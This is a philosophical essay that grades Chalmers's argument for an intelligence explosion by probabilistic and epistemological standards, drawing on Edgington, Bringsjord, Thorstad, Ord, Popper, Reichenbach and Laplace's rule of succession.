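Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains how far confidence can fall between premises and conclusion. Let the doubt about a proposition be one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises:

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

Her proof for two premises uses a matchbox 1 unit long and two broken matches whose lengths, 0.9 and 0.8, stand for the premises' probabilities. The matches total 1.7 in length, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap stands for the cases in which both premises are true. The conclusion is true in all those cases, so its probability is at least 0.7 and the doubt about it is at most 0.3, the sum of the doubts about the premises (0.1 + 0.2). The same reasoning extends to any number of premises.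 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem to Patrick Suppes and adds that the doubt can reach that sum, provided the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

Now take an argument with three premises, each with a probability of 0.7:

1. A will happen.
2. If A happens, B will happen.
3. If B happens, C will happen.

Therefore C will happen. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has this form. Each premise is probable, so by the weakest-link rule the conclusion is probable too. The probability calculus gives the conclusion a lower probability, and how much lower depends on what the 0.7 means for a premise that begins with "if".

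It may be a conditional probability. B then has a 0.7 chance given that A happens, and C has a 0.7 chance given that A and B both do. The multiplication rule, an axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, yields the chance that all three happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Logicians often read "if A, then B" as the weaker claim "either A is false or B is true". That claim is true whenever A is false, so it can have a probability of 0.7 even if B would be unlikely after A. On this reading the doubts about the three premises add up to 0.9, so we can conclude only that C has a probability of at least 0.1. Its probability is exactly 0.1 if there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the three events happens, a 30 per cent chance that only A does, a 30 per cent chance that A and B happen without C, and a 10 per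 cent chance that all three happen. Each premise fails in exactly one of the 30 per cent cases.

People who forecast that one development will lead to another usually have the conditional probability in mind, so 0.343 is the more useful figure. The gap between the two readings closes as the premises improve:

| Probability of each of three premises | Chance of the whole route, on the conditional reading | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion, on the thin reading |
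|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.97 |

Each premise must reach about 0.79, the cube root of one half, for the route to have an even chance, and about 0.83 for the guaranteed minimum to be one half. Longer arguments need even better premises. With ten premises at 0.9, the route has a chance of only 0.35, although its weakest premise is as good as before.

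Weak rationalism, as the 2012 chapter defines it, therefore lets people believe a conclusion because of an argument that, by their own estimates, probably has at least one false premise. The remedy is to require that the premises together make the conclusion probable, not just that each premise is probable.

The probability of C can be higher than 0.343, because C may also come about by another route. Suppose a forecaster gives each premise a probability of 0.7 and thinks that C has a 40 per cent chance even if the route fails. Her probability for C should be 0.343 + 0.657 × 0.4, or about 0.61. Edgington gives a simpler example with one premise: "It's square, so it has four sides." The conclusion can be much more probable than the premise, since plenty of things with four sides aren't square. A conclusion can therefore deserve a higher or lower grade than its weakest premise. Finding a weak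 premise is a reason to rely less on the argument, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

A conclusion is also less doubtful when some of its premises are alternatives to each other. Suppose a man will get to a wedding if he has the day off and either the train or the bus is running. The probability that he has the day off is 0.9, and the probability that each vehicle is running is 0.8. Adding up the doubts gives 0.5, which is too high because he needs only one of the two vehicles. A refined version of Suppes's theorem counts half the doubt about each vehicle, which reduces the total to 0.3.

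### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows what is wrong with the simplest rule for turning probabilities into outright beliefs, which is to believe whatever meets a threshold, such as 99 per cent probability. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. Under this rule, a ticket-holder may therefore believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same of every other ticket. She can validly deduce from these beliefs that no ticket will win, yet she knows that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold short of certainty.

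If each of a million premises carries a doubt of one in a million, the doubts add up to 1, and the premises guarantee no confidence in the conclusion. Adams and Levine pointed out that this is why the paradox depends on having many premises. Edgington describes a similar case without gambling, in which an author believes each statement in her book but is sure that the book contains a mistake somewhere.

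Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried to solve the lottery paradox by grading beliefs, using a lottery of a trillion tickets. "Some ticket will win" is certain, the fifth grade on their scale. "Ticket 1 will lose" gets only the second grade, some presumption in favour, and "no ticket will win" gets the same grade by the weakest-link rule. Because "some ticket will win" and "no ticket will win" are three grades apart, their proviso stops the reasoner from combining them and deriving a contradiction.

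But the reasoner still holds both beliefs, and the system's definitions rule that out. Whatever is certain also has every lower grade, so "some ticket will win" has some presumption in its favour. If "no ticket will win" does too, then each belief is more reasonable than the other, which the definition of "more reasonable than" forbids. The weakest-link rule causes this contradiction by carrying the second grade undiminished through a trillion premises. The probability that no ticket will win is zero, which should have settled that belief's grade under the system's first clause.

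Another response is to deny that high probability is enough for belief. A ticket-holder who knows only the odds has no information about her own ticket. If she reads in a newspaper that a different number won, most people would say that she may now believe she has lost, even though newspapers may misprint more than one number in a million. This response fits how people talk about belief, but its defenders have to explain what the newspaper adds, since the odds alone could make her loss at least as probable. It could also be reasonable to keep the probability threshold and drop the assumption that a person may always combine two beliefs into one. Anyone who does so has to calculate how probable the conclusion of a long deduction is before trusting it.

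### Words and numbers

Edgington would rather work with degrees of confidence than sort people into believers, disbelievers and agnostics. Two sailors may both believe there will be no storm, in the sense that each thinks the chance of avoiding one is better than even. One is almost sure and takes his boat out. The other thinks the chance is only slightly better than even and stays ashore, as does a third sailor who thinks it slightly worse than even. The two who stay ashore have nearly the same opinion, but only one of them counts as a believer. Someone may also sensibly take a harmless medicine with a 40 per cent success rate without believing it will cure her. Edgington admits that people's confidence is rarely exact enough for a number, and she warns against conclusions that depend on small numerical differences.

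Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prefer words to numbers. They say many studies have found that laypeople struggle with raw probabilities, but they cite only one, a 1991 study of jurors, and they did not test whether people understand "evident" any better. A stronger reason is that some propositions cannot sensibly be given a number. They note that it is hard to put a precise probability on what Jack believes, and harder still on what someone else believes about Jack's beliefs.

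Even so, people tend to return to numbers when they combine evidence. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord's group had a program judge whether men in a building were making a bomb. A high-flying drone found nothing useful, and the program rated the threat counterbalanced. It raised the rating to more likely than not after a radar detected two men around a device, then lowered it to unlikely after a low-flying drone's camera showed that the device was a car engine. The program reached these verdicts by numbering the grades from −5 to 5 and multiplying them by a weight for each sensor, a quarter for the radar and a half for the camera. "Evident" is 4 on that scale, so a quarter of "evident" is 1, or "more likely than not". Nothing in the meaning of the words supports that multiplication, whereas multiplying probabilities at least follows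 from an account of what the numbers mean.

A forecaster can use words for single premises and rough numerical ranges when she combines them. If "probable" means between 0.6 and 0.8 to her, and a route has three premises that are each probable given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is between about 0.22 and 0.51. Almost all of that range is below one half, so she has little basis for calling the whole route probable, even though she can call each premise probable.

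## Testing the forecast by the rationalist standard

To test a belief by the rationalist standard, we test an argument for it. We write the argument out with numbered premises, check that the conclusion follows from them, and grade each premise as certain, evident or probable. The argument satisfies the strong form of rationalism if its lowest-graded premise is certain, the moderate form if that premise is evident, and only the weak form if it is probable. Premises often need arguments of their own, which we test the same way.

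Bringsjord and colleagues applied the test to the argument they considered the main basis for believing in the Singularity. Good published this argument in 1965, and Chalmers rebuilt it in 2010.

### From Good's paragraph to three premises

Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would therefore be better than any human at designing machines. It could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

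Chalmers filled in a step of the argument. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design. It can design something more intelligent than any of those, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. This reasoning is valid, but it establishes only one new machine. To get another, we have to assume that the new machine is a better designer than its maker, not just more intelligent, and we have to assume the same at every later stage.

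His argument, slightly reworded, uses AI for machines of at least human level, AI+ for machines above every human, and AI++ for superintelligence:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

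"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument is valid, as Bringsjord and colleagues agree, provided that "absent defeaters" covers the whole period until AI++ arrives. Anyone who wants to conclude that AI++ will arrive within a century would have to defend a much earlier date for premise 1.

### Chalmers's support for each premise

Chalmers's main argument for premise 1 is that people will be able to copy the brain. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. Before long people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might have no mind, but this does not affect the argument because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.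 The doubtful claim is that people will be able to emulate the brain "before long". He based it on the general progress of science and on rough guesses about how many centuries it would take.

Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve will be living on one of those planets, so our existence does not show that it is easy. They added that octopuses, which evolved their intelligence separately from ours, are some evidence that it is easy, and Chalmers agreed. After reading his critics, he still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning,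 which he had listed as another possible path to AI.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Programming is extendible because people can improve almost any program, but ordinary reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an average brain is still average. Brain emulation therefore gives the least support to premise 2, although it is the method that best supports premise 1. Chalmers answered that emulations would help people find an extendible method, for example by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on modified brains. That is reasonable, but it means that someone who expects AI to come from brain emulation should be less confident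 of premise 2 than someone who expects it to come from machine learning.

Premise 3 depends on the *proportionality thesis*, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers suggested a hundredfold gain as an example of what AI++ might require. If instead the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer.

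The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains of this kind would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his formal argument excludes them, because by his definition a machine is the next in the series only if it improves on its maker by at least a fixed amount. This makes the argument valid, but it also makes the premise that there will always be a next machine harder to believe.

During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parallel argument. Suppose we could teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which hardly anyone expects. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than her colleagues does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better than her colleagues' pupils, and human brains have a limited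 capacity to learn. The parallel has the same form as Good's reasoning, so that form can't be what makes an intelligence explosion likely. Defenders have to show that improvements carry over from one generation to the next more reliably in AI design than in teaching. Chalmers said that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

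### Minds that compute more than Turing machines

The 2012 chapter challenged premise 1. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. Given enough time, it can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. But no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as correctly determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines, called super-Turing machines, that could. One of these, the infinite-time Turing machine, completes infinitely many steps and then carries on, so it could run a program through all its steps and then check whether it had stopped.

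Bringsjord and colleagues asked their readers to suppose that human minds are super-Turing, that AI is limited to what Turing machines can do, and that the process by which people create AI is also Turing-computable. If all three are true, AI never reaches the human level. Because these suppositions are consistent with one another, premise 1 can be denied without contradiction. It therefore doesn't follow from the axioms of logic and mathematics, and they concluded that it isn't certain.

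Their conclusion is right, but their reasoning has a gap. On their own scale "I exist" is certain, and that doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics either. They also need the claim that nobody knows about future machines as directly as people know of their own existence. That claim is obviously true, and Chalmers never said that premise 1 was certain. The premise's uncertainty is enough for the argument to fail the strong form of rationalism.

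They then said that the same reasoning shows that none of the three premises is even beyond reasonable doubt, and called this step "water-tight". But an alternative can be consistent without raising a reasonable doubt. If blood matching the defendant's is found at a murder scene, a lawyer can suggest, consistently, that it came from an identical twin unknown to any hospital or relative. If consistency were enough for reasonable doubt, no jury could ever convict anyone, because a lawyer can always invent such a twin.

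A further premise of the chapter is that there is reasonable doubt about whether believers in super-Turing minds are wrong. In support, Bringsjord and colleagues cited earlier work that Bringsjord had co-written, including a book. So this step depends on how strong the case for super-Turing minds is. The best-known argument for them, made by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose, starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind must exceed any such system. A common reply is that the mathematician can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to match her own mind.

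Even a reasonable doubt of this kind would affect only premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 concern what happens if AI reaches the human level, and in the super-Turing story it never does. The effect on premise 1 may also be small. Suppose a reader gives super-Turing minds a 20 per cent chance, and thinks that if they exist there is an even chance that AI can never match them. Her confidence in premise 1 then falls by only ten percentage points.

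The futurist writer Michael Anissimov replied to the chapter in the same volume. He asked what basis there was for thinking that human minds are super-Turing, and he appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, the idea that a Turing machine can compute anything that an algorithm can. Cognitive scientists almost universally suppose, he wrote, that intelligence is a collection of fuzzy algorithms, so a Turing machine can have intelligence. But Bringsjord disputes that human thinking consists entirely of algorithms, and the Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether it does. Anissimov also argued from history. People once thought that an immaterial soul moved their bodies and that they were separate from the animals, and science overturned both beliefs. This gives some reason to expect that the belief in super-Turing minds will be overturned too, but it is an induction from a few cases.

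In a related journal article, Bringsjord argued that machines at the Turing level can never create super-Turing ones, and that humans are super-Turing while AI is not. Chalmers gave four replies. One was that mice and Einstein may belong to the same computational class, so machines could become vastly more intelligent without leaving theirs. Another was that the mathematics limits only what a machine can make from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, a machine that could observe and manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing device, much as a person can light a fire without being hot enough to burn wood.

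Chalmers's remaining replies bear directly on the 2012 chapter. He saw little reason to think that humans are super-Turing, since he thought the arguments from Gödel fail. And if humans are super-Turing, then presumably some natural process in the brain makes them so, and engineers could exploit that process in a machine. This is a strong reply, because the forecast is about machines in general. To resist it, Bringsjord would have to say that the process isn't natural or that engineers could never use it. Chalmers allowed that the mind might depend on non-physical processes that nobody can copy. He thought there was little evidence for this, but didn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

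Bringsjord and colleagues also denied that premise 1 is probable. They argued that despite hardware far faster than the brain and two thousand years of work on formal reasoning, no machine could yet write simple programs as well as a mediocre novice. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". AI systems now write such programs routinely.

### Thorstad on growth

A more damaging criticism concerns premise 3. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denied that anyone has given good reasons to expect a long period of accelerating growth after that, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

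Ordinary growth would not be fast enough, because at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. Many defenders have therefore proposed hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad recalled a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but the population at the end of that year is a little over eight billion.

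He gave five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond where people have already caught the careless ones. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took so many more researchers and so much more money that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold.
- Bottlenecks slow a whole process down. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster.
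- Materials, energy and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers had written that a small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thought Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer. Both objections are good. The proportionality thesis concerns dozens of generations,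 and one early success is very weak evidence for it.

Thorstad seems less sure how much his own argument shows. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a draft with the same title, but the published abstract calls them "undersupported". An undersupported premise may be merely counterbalanced, while an implausible one is less probable than its denial. Elsewhere in the published paper, he still wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but his five reasons don't establish that much.

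### Answers to Thorstad

Thorstad's point about chess ratings is the easiest to answer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) explained that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating means that a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other, and it is unclear which scale is closer to "intelligence". This removes one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt but gives no reason for confidence.

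The difficulty of finding ideas is a more serious problem, but economists can include it in a model and still get an explosion. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. In a standard model that Ord discusses, the growth rate of *A* is

growth rate = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant, λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, just as Thorstad expects. But suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the same computers run more of these systems, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up, even though every new idea is harder to find than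 the last. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the names "foom" and "fizzle" for these two outcomes.

Thorstad knew that some defenders use models with diminishing returns. These models shift the question from whether returns diminish to how fast, which people can try to measure. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *rebooting the singularity*, combined such a model with evidence from machine learning. In an online discussion of their paper, a critic attacked the assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do about twice as much research. Kirk-Giannini gave the example of a company that makes copies of one talented researcher, Ava. He argued that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires ever more people has to settle for weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for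 a couple of copies, but replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. This worry is fair because the model depends on the assumption holding for a very large number of copies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of the most important potential bottleneck, a shortage of computing power for experiments. They examined how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024 as the price of each changed. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that staff and computing could easily replace each other. (If the elasticity is above 1, extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power; if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress.) When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as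 the leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which implies a severe bottleneck. With 27 data points and much guesswork about what the companies spent, they could not tell which model was right.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and human staff stopped growing. In his model, AI has to learn to do more kinds of research task and to do each one with less computing. Progress keeps accelerating only if the rate of return on each kind of improvement is above 1. He estimated returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it does not settle the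 question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models disagree.

A 49 per cent chance is almost exactly counterbalanced, but it isn't the probability of premise 3. AI++ could arrive without an explosion in Tadepalli's sense, because companies will probably go on adding computers. Steady growth might also be enough. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a hundredfold in just over 13 years, well within the "decades" Chalmers allowed. On the other hand, an explosion in the efficiency of AI researchers might stop before it produced anything as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Ord pointed out that models of this kind describe a growing workforce, and that nobody has yet modelled the growth of intelligence itself.

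Ord agrees with Thorstad that growth to infinity is unlikely. In an old example, computing speed doubles in two years, the faster machines double it again in one, then in six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This works only if the time each generation takes can shrink towards zero. If no generation can take less than a week, at most about 200 fit into four years, and speed stays finite. Ord thinks some such minimum is very likely, because training a model or building a chip takes time. He thinks growth could still accelerate for a while, then settle into a very fast exponential before levelling off. That might be enough for premise 3, which doesn't require infinite growth.

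Thorstad's objection to relying on a short stretch of progress still holds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise says that gains over a few generations of present systems do not imply sustained acceleration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an explosion plausible and the evidence inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

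Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's second defence was to distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and to argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In October 2025, Thorstad complained in the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that people keep backpedalling to weaker versions when challenged. People can reasonably defend a weaker claim if they believe it. But Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, and a defence of slower or shorter growth supports that conclusion only if the growth still reaches AI++.

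### How the argument does

Chalmers's argument fails both the strong and moderate forms of rationalism, because no premise about unbuilt machines is evident. Whether it satisfies the weak form depends on premise 3, since premises 1 and 2 are at least probable given centuries and the absence of defeaters. Premise 3 looks roughly counterbalanced if "soon after" means a few years, and perhaps somewhat better if it means several decades.

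A person who grades premise 3 as counterbalanced must conclude under the weakest-link rule that the argument does not make superintelligence probable. If she believes in superintelligence anyway and has no better argument, she is a fideist by the 2012 definition. Bringsjord and colleagues would then be right about her, but the reason would be doubts about growth, not the possibility that human minds might be super-Turing. Someone more optimistic could give the premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. He satisfies weak rationalism as the chapter words it, but the chance that all three steps happen is 0.486, so by his own figures this route to superintelligence is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

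### Popper on predicting knowledge

Sceptics have a deductive argument of their own. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second premise holds because working out a future discovery today would mean making that discovery today. He added that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results, because it would have to finish the work first, when it would be too late for a prediction.

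Applied to superintelligence, the argument could run as follows:

1. Superintelligence will arrive only if somebody makes discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can rationally predict a discovery before somebody makes it.
3. Anyone who rationally predicts superintelligence has to predict those discoveries.

Therefore nobody can rationally predict superintelligence.

This argument is valid, but it uses "predict a discovery" in two senses. Predicting what a discovery will be, in full detail, amounts to making it, so in that sense premise 2 is true. Predicting *that* somebody will solve a problem is much easier. A woman can be confident that the world chess champion will beat her uncle, even though she can't predict the champion's moves. If she could, she could play just as well. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that machines will have some ability without having the ability herself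 or knowing how to build it. She only needs to predict that somebody will make the necessary discoveries, and in that sense premise 2 is false.

Premise 1 is open to doubt too. Chalmers thought that brute-force emulation of a brain could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, and that experiments on the emulation could provide that understanding later.

Popper's argument is more effective against a forecast that names a year than against one that allows centuries. The woman has seen the champion play, but nobody has seen anyone build a superintelligence. A forecaster can't say when people will make a missing discovery without knowing how hard it is, and often that becomes clear only after someone has made it. Vinge made a similar point in his comment on the 2012 chapter, where he thought that reasoning backed by experiment is rarely possible about future progress in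 science and engineering. Where it is possible, he said, it amounts to the computer scientist Alan Kay's advice that the best way to predict the future is to invent it.

### What strong rationalism forbids

Strong rationalism, which Bringsjord and colleagues hold, forbids belief in tomorrow's sunrise for the same reason it forbids belief in next year's eclipse. Some unknown force might stop the Earth turning tonight, and no certain truth, such as 1 = 1 or "I exist", rules this out.

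The rationalist standard also forbids belief in more serious events than the sunrise, which may be too near and too ordinary to count as an unseen future event. Suppose a doctor tells a man that without treatment his cancer will kill him in about two years. The predicted death gives him a reason to change his life, it lies beyond the immediate future, and nobody has seen it happen. He has no proof of it from premises that are certain, so a strong rationalist would forbid him to believe it. The rationalist would also forbid him to believe that he will survive without treatment, but would let him believe that he either will or won't die within two years.

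A strong rationalist could answer that the man doesn't need the belief, because his death is probable on the evidence and that is reason enough to accept the treatment. This is sensible, but anyone who expects superintelligence can say the same thing. She can say that it is probable on the evidence instead of saying that she believes in it, and keep exactly the same plans, so strong rationalism would change only how she describes her attitude.

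Bringsjord and colleagues do not seem to follow the rule themselves. They expected computers to be able to drive every vehicle on the planet fairly soon, which would put millions of drivers out of work. Nobody had seen this happen, and they offered no proof that it would.

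## Testing the forecast by the empiricist standard

Even without proof that superintelligence will arrive, observations may support the forecast. Whether they can ever be enough to justify belief depends on the kind of empiricism applied.

### Perceiving the event

Strict empiricism rules out believing that superintelligence will arrive, just as it rules out believing in next year's eclipse, because nobody can perceive either event in advance. It also rules out believing that superintelligence will not arrive by 2030, because nobody has yet observed the years until then. Sceptics who dismiss the forecast because nobody has perceived the machines, but then believe that the forecast is false, violate their own standard.

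Even the arrival of the machine might not satisfy a strict empiricist. Suppose a laboratory switches on a computer in 2035 that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task. Visitors would see racks of chips and text on a screen. They would have to infer that the machine outperforms the best mathematicians and lawyers from test results, most of which other people collected.

Bringsjord and colleagues probably did not intend so severe a rule, since they counted Habermas's and Swinburne's arguments as empiricist even though neither man had witnessed the events he argued about. An empiricist about the future also has to reason by induction from available evidence to something unwitnessed.

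### Hume's problem and Reichenbach's reply

Hume asked what justifies the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In modern wording, his argument runs:

1. Every prediction goes beyond what the person making it has perceived or remembers.
2. To reach the prediction, she must assume that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.
3. She cannot prove this assumption by logic, because there is no contradiction in a pattern that breaks tomorrow.
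4. She cannot support it by experience without arguing in a circle. The future has resembled the past so far, but she can conclude that it will go on doing so only by making the same assumption again.
5. Only logic or experience could support it.

Therefore she has no good argument for the assumption.

The argument applies equally to every prediction. It gives no more reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive than that a kettle will boil tomorrow, so a sceptic cannot fairly use it against AI forecasts alone.

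In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that people should use it anyway. Suppose an event happens in some fraction of cases, and this fraction settles towards a fixed value as cases accumulate. Someone who always predicts that the final value will be close to the fraction seen so far must, by definition, eventually be right and stay right. If the fraction never settles, there is no final value for any method to find. Induction therefore works if any method does. This holds even if a clairvoyant can predict successfully, since anyone who kept a record of her predictions would have inductive grounds for trusting her. Reichenbach compared the user of induction to a fisherman in an unexplored part of the sea, who doesn't know whether there are any fish but will catch none unless he casts his net.

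This is a good reason to use induction in general, but it is not much help with a particular forecast, because "eventually" could mean after a million cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon complained that Reichenbach's account of probability leaves people with no way to find out what any probability is. Other rules also have the same guarantee. For example, a rule that adds 50 divided by the number of cases to the observed fraction will be badly wrong after 100 cases and almost exactly right after a million. Reichenbach's argument does not show that the ordinary rule, which uses the observed fraction alone, is better in the meantime.

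The ordinary rule has particular trouble with first occurrences. Superintelligence has not arrived in any year so far, so the observed fraction is zero and the rule predicts that it never will. In 1900 the same reasoning would have ruled out powered aeroplanes. Reichenbach's answer was to correct one induction by another. Chemists of his day had never melted carbon, but nearly every other substance had melted when heated enough, so they expected carbon to melt at a higher temperature. Somebody who expects superintelligence can similarly argue that machines have overtaken people at arithmetic and chess and will overtake them at the rest. This is a better argument than counting the years without superintelligence. But chemists had good reason to think of melting as one process that all solids can undergo. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single scale of intelligence are reasons to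 doubt that chess and comforting a widow are alike in any such way.

### Seventy years without superintelligence

More than a century before Reichenbach, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid the answer zero. He treated probability as a measure of ignorance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calculated the probability of an event by listing the cases about which a person is equally undecided and dividing the number of favourable cases by the total. His *rule of succession* extends this idea to events whose underlying chance is unknown.

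Applied to superintelligence, the rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every year, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Averaged over all those values, the probability of *n* years in a row without the event is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *m* such years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that *m* more years will pass without the event, given that *n* already have. Subtracting the result from 1 gives:

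P(event within the next *m* years) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. Counting from that year, the chance of superintelligence in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. Other starting points are also defensible. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted its methods. Anyone who thinks that only research of this kind could produce superintelligence should count from 2012.

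| Counting from | Years without superintelligence | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 10/81, about 12% |
| 2012, the image-recognition contest | 14 | 10/25, or 40% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 10/15, about 67% |

The set of cases that a forecaster counts is called the *reference class*, and here the choice of class affects the forecast more than anything that happened in those years. A later start date raises the probability only because it leaves fewer years without superintelligence to count. The formula contains no information about progress. With no years at all, it gives 10/11, so a person who had never observed any AI research would be 91 per cent sure of superintelligence within a decade. That figure comes entirely from treating every possible value of the yearly chance as equally likely, which puts the chance for the first year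 at one half.

The same formula gives a time machine a 12.3 per cent chance of arriving within ten years if people have been trying to build one for 70 years. It can also give inconsistent results. If no superintelligence has been built in 70 years of trying, the formula gives each of nine countries a 12.3 per cent chance of building the first one in the coming decade. These chances add up to 111 per cent, although at most one country can be first.

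Years may be the wrong thing to count. A few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If the next ten years will contain as much research as the last 70, a forecaster could count units of research instead, with 70 so far and 70 in the next decade. The chance then becomes 70/141, or just under one half.

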